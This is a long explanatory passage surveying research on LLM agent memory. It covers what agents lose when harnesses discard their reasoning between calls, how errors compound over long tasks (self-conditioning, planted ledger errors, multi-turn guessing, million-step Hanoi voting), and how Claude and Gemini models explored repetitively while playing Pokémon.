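Some newer interfaces keep a model's reasoning between turns, so the model can store its secret privately by writing it there. It must still apply the secret correctly at every turn, and GPT-4o's contradictions about an object named in its input show that a model can fail to do this. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore propose moving both storage and scoring out of the model. A server draws the number at random and stores it where the model cannot read it, and ordinary code scores each guess. Before the first guess, the server publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the number, so the player can check afterwards that nobody changed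 it. The model only has to report the scores accurately.

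## Reasoning discarded between steps: what agents lose and when it matters

In Hangman, the secret word disappeared along with the reasoning in which the model had chosen it. An agent doing ordinary work can lose its conclusions the same way. Before each action, a reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace*, text for its own use in which it interprets the last result and decides what to do next. If the harness includes only the action and its result in the next call, the model can see what it did but not why.

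Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning is a fairly clean test of whether memory keeps its reasoning coherent, because the model, the task, and the record of actions and results can all stay the same.

### How an interface drops the reasoning

In ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, the model writes a thought and then an action, and the software adds both to the trajectory along with the resulting observation, so every later call includes the earlier thoughts. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces today's division of a reply into reasoning and action back to ReAct. However, reasoning models now write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning per turn, and providers return this text separately from the reply or hide it, which makes it easy to leave out of later calls.

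MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, writes the difference as two update rules in its technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Let Hₜ be the history before step t, rₜ the reasoning, aₜ the action and oₜ the result. In simplified notation:

- reasoning kept: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)
- reasoning dropped: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

Whether reasoning is kept between calls often depends on the interface the developer uses. Coffey and Mital (2025) explain in *Why we built the Responses API* that OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, drops the reasoning between calls. The newer one, Responses, keeps it in encrypted form and adds it to later inputs without showing it to the developer.

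Developers can also lose the reasoning by accident. A week after releasing its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) reported that many applications did not send the model's earlier reasoning back to it, even through interfaces that allowed this. DeepSeek's V3.2 model keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and discards it when the user sends a new message. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) warns that some harnesses may not benefit fully from this rule because they pass tool results to the model as if they were user messages.

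For example, an agent might be repairing an online shop in which a test reports a total one cent too high. The agent reads the currency converter and the tax module. In its reasoning, it first suspects the converter, then notices in the log that the error also affects orders that need no conversion. It concludes that the tax module rounds items individually before adding them up, and it opens the refunds module to see whether refunds use the same function. If the harness drops the reasoning, the next input contains the log, the three files and the commands that opened them, but not the diagnosis or the reason for ruling out the converter.

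All the evidence is still there, so the model can work out the diagnosis again. That takes time, and each new attempt is another chance to blame the converter. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper reports that when reasoning was discarded early, the model reasoned through the whole problem again for each tool call. If the model had chosen between equally good options, such as two repairs, it could not reliably recover that choice by reasoning again.

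### The makers' own comparisons

MiniMax and OpenAI have each published scores for a model with and without its earlier reasoning. MiniMax tested M2 on five benchmarks. OpenAI's comparison, in its *GPT-5 prompting guide*, uses the retail part of tau-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and using the shop's tools.

| Model and benchmark | Kind of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference in points |
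|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2, Tau² | Customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| M2, BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| M2, GAIA | Questions that require several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| M2, xBench | Professional tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| M2, SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5, tau-bench Retail | Customer service | 78.2 | 73.9 | 4.3 |

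All six differences favour keeping the reasoning, but the largest is about ten times the smallest. The difference for software repair may be small because code and test results already hold most of what the agent needs to know. Customer service tasks leave less information in files, but that cannot fully explain the larger difference there, since GPT-5 lost far less than M2 on a similar kind of task.

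In its technical report of May 2026, MiniMax again tested the effect of removing the reasoning of earlier turns before each call. The report names deep search and software engineering as the tasks with particularly large effects, but it gives no scores for this comparison, and software repair had shown the smallest effect in November. The sentence describing the result is also garbled, and its literal meaning is that the removal produced the gains. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reads it as saying that removal lowered performance, which is surely the intended meaning.

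MiniMax and OpenAI reported these figures themselves, and both recommend the setting that scored higher. MiniMax gives no margins of error. OpenAI calls its improvements statistically significant but does not say how many runs they are based on.

A model trained with its earlier reasoning always in the input may do badly without it partly because the input is unfamiliar. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. MiniMax also built M2 around this practice. Removing the reasoning from such a model both takes away information and changes the input format, so a drop in the score could be due to either or both.

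The largest published gains come from tests that changed even more things at once. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must discover. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's own, where it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and the model appeared to work the game out again each time. But the official harness also cut off the oldest part of the history when the text grew too long, whereas OpenAI's used compaction.

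ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, later tested a newer model itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6 percent with retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each condition once, as it usually does, but a gap of 36 points is unlikely to be noise.

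Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses, rather than retained reasoning, probably accounts for much of the improvement. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little private reasoning to retain, and the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. The improvement is good evidence that Astra's own notes were an inadequate record of the game, but weaker evidence that retaining reasoning traces helps.

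### Outside tests on smaller models

Independent researchers have run the narrower comparison on open-weight models. Li and colleagues tested eight of them on a tool-use benchmark in which the user makes two to eight requests in a row. In one condition, the model received all its earlier reasoning. In another, the software deleted the reasoning from before the user's latest request but kept every action and result. Scoring was blind to condition, and each condition ran with three random seeds.

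| Model | Success, reasoning kept | Success, reasoning deleted | Sessions with a repeated call, kept | Sessions with a repeated call, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
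| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 37.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 16.8% | 22.7% |

Two models did much worse, two improved by a small but statistically reliable amount (Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-14B), and the other four showed no clear difference. Size does not explain the pattern, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include both the worst affected and one of the least affected. Li and colleagues also varied how much of the old reasoning they deleted for Qwen3-32B. On a subset of 200 tasks, its success rate stayed between 53.0 and 56.5 percent whether they removed none, some or all of it.

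Baichuan's collapse seems too complete to be explained by missing facts. The actions and results were still in its input, so a model that had only forgotten a conclusion should sometimes have reached it again. In one session, Baichuan changed directory and then did nothing more. Li and colleagues interpret the old reasoning as a scaffold that keeps such a model on track. The collapse could also have happened because the model couldn't handle a history in an unfamiliar format, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

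By Luo and colleagues' argument, an agent without memory should repeat work it has already done. This happened in some sessions. Qwen3-8B finished one task in 6 calls with its reasoning and needed 410 without it, although on another task it needed only one extra call. R1-Distill-14B issued the same command 418 times in a session where the software had deleted the reasoning from only the early turns. Under that partial deletion, the share of its sessions with a repeated call rose from 16.8 to 66.4 percent. For most models, however, the share hardly changed, and GLM-Z1-9B repeated itself less often but failed more. An agent that has lost track of its work may repeat calls, start over or stop.

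An earlier study found a benefit for one of the models that Li and colleagues found unaffected. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same family of tasks and reports gains of roughly 3 to 5 percent from keeping the reasoning. Changing the random seed alone could move a score by about 3 percent, so these gains are not far above the noise, although the study averaged over three seeds. How the software formats the history had a larger effect, 6 to 8 percent, so differences between the two test set-ups could easily explain the disagreement.

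Keeping old reasoning can also hurt performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash with and without its earlier reasoning in conversations with a social or persuasive goal. Keeping the reasoning lowered the average score in social role-play, emotional support and appeals for donations, and raised it only in bargaining. DeepSeek's V4 models keep all reasoning in sessions that use tools and discard it in ordinary chat, according to the V4 documentation cited in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

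### Deleting the predictable parts

If some old reasoning is useful and some is clutter, a harness might delete selectively. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tried this on 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their method works as follows after each step:

1. The software splits the new reasoning into blocks at the blank lines.
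2. A second, frozen model reads the whole history and, at each token of a block, gives its probabilities for what that token will be.
3. The software computes the entropy of those probabilities, h = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where v runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is 0 if the second model is certain of the next token and 1 bit if it is torn equally between two.
4. It averages the entropy over each block, and replaces the 80 percent of blocks with the lowest averages by a short placeholder.

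The actions, tool calls and results stay, but the reasoning blocks are permanently deleted. The idea is that a passage adds little information if another model could have predicted it from its context.

The average reward, a task score between 0 and 1, rose from 0.699 to 0.718. The agent processed 25.5 percent fewer input tokens and generated 14.4 percent fewer output tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models normally keep all their reasoning in tool-using sessions, so this history, full of placeholders, must have been unfamiliar to them too, but it evidently did no great harm on average.

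The average hides a split, though.

| Domain | Tasks | Full reasoning | Predictable blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 |
| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 |

Only security improved. On the other 200 tasks combined, the reward fell from about 0.765 to 0.721. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, deleting a random 5 percent of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points out of 100, almost as much as deleting all the reasoning did. If reasoning were harmful in general, deleting so little of it would be unlikely to help that much, so the cause may be something specific to the unmodified agent's security runs.

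The web results are also unstable. The same method lowered the web score by 2.2 points on the full benchmark and by 9 on a set of 40 tasks, but raised it by 19.5 on the set of 80. The study therefore supports the claim that an agent can lose most of its old reasoning and still do about as well overall, at lower cost, but it doesn't establish that forgetting improves an agent's performance.

Other ways of shortening the history did worse. On the set of 40 tasks, Wang and colleagues tested eleven published methods that compress, summarise or store an agent's history, and all eleven scored 1.6 to 33.8 points below the unmodified agent. The narrowest of three sliding windows, which drops old actions and results along with the reasoning, lowered the score by 11 points. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the results are a reason not to assume that any memory module beats a plain transcript.

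Deleting more text did not reliably save more computation either. Removing a random 10 percent of the reasoning tokens cut the total input by 60.5 percent, whereas removing 20 percent cut it by only 44.0 percent. A changed history leads the agent to different actions and results, which can make the task longer or shorter. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. Suppose the deletion changes the probabilities of the next action by at most ε at each step (in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions). Then one can pair the random choices of the agents with and without the deletion so that their trajectories match for all K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, this lower bound is only 36 percent.

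### Where the conclusion is stored

To find out which reasoning an agent will need again, Wang and colleagues examined 265 points between steps, taken from 31 tasks. At 52 of these points, a plan, constraint or conclusion about the task existed only in the agent's reasoning. At the other 213, whatever mattered was already in code, files, tool output or other feedback from the environment.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the agent later derived something again, reasoned further about it or changed its plan. It did at least one of these after 67.3 percent of the points with an unwritten conclusion and 36.2 percent of the others. They call this "future behavioral risk", but it is not a failure rate, because an agent that rethinks its plan may be either wasting effort or correcting a mistake.

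Part of the gap comes from differences between tasks, since a hard task may produce both more unwritten conclusions and more replanning. Within the same task, the gap shrinks from 31 to 19.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 37.1, so the effect could be very large or close to zero. Because nobody assigned the conclusions to be written or unwritten, other differences between those moments could still explain the remaining gap. For instance, a conclusion that the agent has not yet acted on may be more recent and less settled.

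For that reason Wang and colleagues also intervened directly. They restarted the agent from a saved point in an office task, with different parts of its reasoning removed, and scored the result against a set of rules:

| Reasoning available | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

Keeping only the latest reasoning was enough. This suggests that the agent no longer needed the older traces, either because it had already acted on them or because the latest trace repeated what still mattered. These numbers are uncertain, though, because deleting all the reasoning gave 0.815 instead of 0.675 in another comparison that seems to start from the same point. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. In that comparison, the agent wrote about four times as much new reasoning after the deletion.

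Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, it scored 0.759 whether or not its earlier reasoning was cleared. But it wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning when the old reasoning was gone, which suggests that the code did not preserve everything the model had worked out.

Another test hid a result instead of the reasoning. The agent had run a program and received an error message. In all nine trials where the message stayed in its input, the agent went straight to editing the file. When the message was hidden, it ran a command again and got the same error in all nine trials. Keeping that one message in the input was enough to prevent this repeated exploration.

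Wang and colleagues also give an exact condition for deleting reasoning safely: given the history the harness keeps, the model must choose each action with the same probabilities whether or not it also sees the deleted reasoning. The deletion then has no effect on how the task unfolds, and the kept history is what reinforcement learning calls a sufficient state. Nobody can check this condition for every possible history, but there may be usable warning signs. A simple classifier that read the internal values of a separate model predicted whether the agent would later rethink, with an AUROC of 0.844. This means that, given one point that led to rethinking and one that did not, the classifier would score the first higher about 84 percent of the time.

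The agent in the online shop can meet the condition by writing down its diagnosis. Suppose that, before opening the refunds module, it saves three lines to a file: the tax module rounds each item before adding; the converter is not the cause, because orders without conversion are also wrong; the next step is to check refunds and then change the rounding. The command that saves the file is an action, so its text stays in the transcript even if the harness deletes all the reasoning. The next call therefore includes the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the plan. If the harness later compacts the transcript, the agent can reopen the file. Many coding agents continue a project across sessions in this way.

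The fix itself would store part of the information in the note. The changed line in the tax module shows where the agent located the fault, but not that the agent considered the converter and ruled it out. Without the note, a later call that meets another rounding error might investigate the converter from the beginning. A correct note prevents this. But if the agent had wrongly blamed the converter, the file would pass that mistake to every later call that read it, whereas an agent that had lost its reasoning would at least have to look at the evidence again.

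## Long executions: how errors accumulate over thousands of steps

An agent that has blamed the wrong module for a failure will probably base its next steps on that diagnosis. Luo and colleagues list accumulating errors as one of three symptoms of statelessness. But agents also accumulate errors when their whole history is in the input, and in several experiments that history is part of the cause, so adding memory won't necessarily solve the problem.

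### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Like the corridor agent with its hundred junctions, an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes 100 of them only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it completes them 90 percent of the time. Success falls to one half at

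n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks minor on a test of single questions, but it makes the tasks an agent can complete ten times as long.

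Small differences between current models grow in the same way. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tracks agents through command-line tasks segment by segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 percent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent. Over six segments, 47 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs succeeded, compared with 16 percent of GLM-5.3-Flash's. These figures illustrate the formula but do not test it, because the averages are geometric means, and their sixth powers equal the six-segment success rates by definition.

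The formula assumes that agents never recover from an error and that p stays the same whatever has happened before, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

Models often recover from errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an error in a model's written reasoning, on questions the model had answered correctly, and let the model continue. Only about 28 percent of the continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer. Another 27 percent corrected it, and 45 percent reached the right answer without mentioning it. Agents can also try again. On the hard web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5 percent with 100 steps and 76.5 percent with 200. Errors can also make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

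It is harder to find out whether the error rate stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on, but objects that this cannot be inferred from curves of success against task length. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 10 percent per step and the other half 0.1 percent. Although no run becomes more reliable, the average failure rate falls from about 5 percent at the first step to 0.15 percent after fifty, because nearly all runs on the hard tasks have ended by then.

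Zhao therefore compared identical steps in tasks of different lengths. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, worked through a chain of either 24 or 48 small calculations, with the same first 24 in both. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. A further experiment indicated that most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A longer input can therefore make a step harder even before the agent has made a mistake.

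### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57.

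Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If the error rate were constant, that would mean about 95 percent accuracy per turn.

The transcript contained the dictionary, the words and all the earlier totals, so the models had lost no information. In separate tests, they looked up single words and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly. Their accuracy at keeping a running total slowly declined even when the user gave them the numbers directly, and it was considerably lower when they also had to look the numbers up.

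Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If length alone caused the decline, the share of wrong answers would not affect accuracy.

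Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, 100 turns of correct history barely reduced accuracy, but planted errors still did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language models learn to predict likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total. A harness that preserves the full transcript therefore also preserves errors that make new ones more likely.

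Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces did not refer to those answers, so the models may have recalculated the total from the words in the transcript. The training may also matter, because prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

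Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in ten thousand additions.

Later work suggests that reasoning does not fully solve this problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent. The new attempts tended to contain errors with the same structure as the old ones, and neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check eliminated the effect. A reasoning model can ignore a wrong total and recalculate it, but a failed attempt contains a whole line of argument,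 which may be harder to ignore.

It is less certain how much this matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They warn that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is subjective.

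### One wrong number

An old error can also do damage without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and gave it a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Serval then raised the count by 10 in one of the model's own earlier lines. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Each new step correctly added one to the previous count. When the software inserted the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

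Memory systems typically add text to the input, so Serval also tested what added text does to the count.

| Text added before each message | Steps | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 of 20 |
| List of codes already seen | 400 | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text | 400 | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text | 200 | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence | 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the true count | 200 | 0 of 20 |

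The list of codes was meant to help with recognising duplicates, and it cut errors in that task to about a quarter, but it made another kind of state less accurate. A single reminder of the true count, given after the first error, corrected the count for at least five steps in only 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

This is a small study of one small model without reasoning, and its counter task is trivial. The software also had access to the true count, which a real harness often would not. Still, the results suggest that how much history an agent's input contains matters less than whether the input gives the current state correctly.

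### Early guesses that persist

In conversation, the first error is often a guess made before the user has given all the details. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. But the user hasn't yet mentioned that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

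Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower when instructions arrived in parts than when the model received the complete instruction at once. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, so the models lost more reliability than ability. They guessed missing details, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

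A further comparison separates the effect of missing information from the effect of the earlier conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when it received them one by one. When the user ended the piecemeal conversation by restating every piece, the score rose to 76.6, still about 14 points below the score for the same information without the earlier conversation. Even a perfect record of the user's requirements would not have made up that difference as long as the model's own early attempts stayed in the input.

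The problem persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models and found losses of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped when the model had to write calls to software tools (+0.223) and hurt when it had to write code (−0.133), perhaps because an early draft of a program is worth keeping.

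Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misread what users intend. That could explain the early guesses. But Li, Li and colleagues blanked out the model's replies without changing the user's messages, so the replies must do some harm of their own.

Retrieval does not solve the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), some systems that searched for documents found the evidence they needed but failed to use it across turns, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

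### A million moves without an error

If an agent's history can mislead it, a harness could leave the history out and pass on only the current state. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

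In the new experiment, a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning, made each move. Its input contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy:

1. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The call returned a move and the resulting position, and the harness passed both to the next call, without any earlier moves. Although each worker was stateless, the system kept state through the position and the previous move, which served as external memory in the wide sense. This memory was tiny, since 32 bits are enough to record where 20 disks are.

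A small, correct input still leaves occasional errors. A worker that is right 99.9 percent of the time has less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of making a million moves without a mistake. For each move, the harness therefore made several calls and accepted an answer only once it had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

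pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the harness accepts a wrong answer about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has about a 99.9 percent chance of success. Raising k by one makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times as long requires a lead only one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, which meant at least three calls per move and more than three million in all, and their system solved the puzzle without an error.

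Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the calls do not all make the same mistake. To make shared mistakes rarer, the harness discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were often signs of confusion, and any answer in the wrong format, including positions that did not contain all 20 disks exactly once. It then called the model again. Some moves were still unusually hard. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting because many calls mistook the bottom disk of one stack for the top one.

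Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with its running sum. The samples at each turn presumably shared the same flawed history, so they may have tended to err together. The model stayed accurate for longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns, because the latest total was all it needed from the past.

Meyerson and colleagues did not run the same voting scheme with the full history in the input, so their experiment cannot show how much of the success came from the small state and how much from voting and rejection. But they found that the error rate per move was about the same for small and large numbers of disks, which suggests that task length no longer affected the worker's accuracy on each move.

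### When the state has no exact description

The puzzle suits this method because a few lines of text contain everything about the past that the next move depends on. This meets the condition under which Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can safely forget its reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the models the strategy, which a short ordinary program could have followed. They say their experiment tests whether models can carry out a plan, not find one.

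A software project or a negotiation has no such description, so the agent must judge which facts will matter later, and it may judge wrongly. If it rewrites its summary at every step and has a 1 percent chance each time of losing a particular fact, the risk compounds as it does for actions, and the fact has less than an even chance of surviving 69 rewrites. Saving the fact once, without rewriting it, avoids this loss, but a false entry saved this way would also persist.

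Voting is also harder in such tasks. Two correct descriptions of a Hanoi position are identical, but two good summaries of a project rarely are, so the harness cannot pick a winner by counting matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but its judgments could be wrong too.

Current models still struggle with long chains of dependent steps in less tidy settings. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell least when the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around the model seems to matter here as well.

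*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) applies the small-state idea to work on a computer desktop. A manager reads a written task state and assigns one subtask at a time to a worker with a fresh, limited context. The harness adds a fact to the state only after an independent check. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the harness raised the share of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 2.8 to 8.3 percent. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0 to 34.3 percent. Both models still failed most of the tasks, and the small state may explain only part of the gain because the harness also adds planning and checking.

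## Repeated attempts: Pokémon runs and a reminder agent for terminal and service tasks

The first symptom of statelessness that Luo and colleagues describe is redundant exploration. This is easy to see in video games, where an agent can spend days searching rooms it has already searched. Since early 2025, several language models have played Pokémon games in public. In these role-playing games, the player walks through towns, caves and buildings, trains creatures to fight, and must win eight badges before the final battles. A complete game takes a model thousands or tens of thousands of steps, usually far more than one context window can hold, so the agent relies on what the harness carries over from earlier steps.

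### What the harnesses kept

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a harness that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built for Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. The harness read the game's memory and turned most of what was on the screen into text. It kept recent actions in the input, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. It also kept a list of the agent's current goals and a map that started blank and filled in as the player explored. The map recorded the type of each square and how often the player had visited it.

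A visit count directly addresses redundant exploration. Ordinary software wrote the map, so the model could not enter anything false in it. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang defends the map by arguing that people build mental maps as they play, which language models could not yet do on their own. Letting the model write free-form notes was still only an idea for later.

David Hershey of Anthropic ran a separate stream in which Claude models played Pokémon Red with a simpler harness. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outside description of the set-up, the software preserved a knowledge base and summarized the history once it passed a set number of turns. The prompt included an instruction to use this knowledge base rather than trust what the model already knew about the game. Claude depended on its own notes for anything older than its recent history.

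Those notes improved from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had written 31 files, mostly records of what game characters had said. Claude Opus 4.6 had earned three badges, and it had 10 files sorted into folders and a list of lessons from its failures. One entry recorded that a wall was solid along a stretch of 20 squares, so the agent would not need to test it again. But the later model was also better at seeing and reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much of its progress came from better notes.

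### Where the agents went in circles

Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the top of a gym, a building where the player can win a badge. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, an account based on long viewing of the stream, explains that the player had to cut down a small tree to get in. The tree was in plain view, but the agent tried to walk through walls and cut through the roof. It gave up and worked on other parts of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

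The same model later spent just over 50,000 steps in an eleven-storey office building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It checked the same floors repeatedly for weeks, according to a follow-up post, *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*. It needed a key card that was lying on the ground, but it usually overlooked it or dismissed it as an unimportant character.

Forgetting alone can hardly explain such a long search. Suppose a card is equally likely to be on any of eleven floors, and the agent always recognises it on the right floor. An agent that records which floors it has searched needs six checks on average, while one that remembers nothing and picks a floor at random each time needs eleven. The chance that the forgetful agent still hasn't found the card after 110 checks is (10/11)¹¹⁰, or about 1 in 36,000. Forgetting does more harm in a maze, where an agent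 can undo its progress by walking back, but a search becomes endless only if the agent never looks in the right place or fails to recognise what it is looking for. A perfect record might have made things worse for Opus 4.5 by marking the floor where the card was as already searched.

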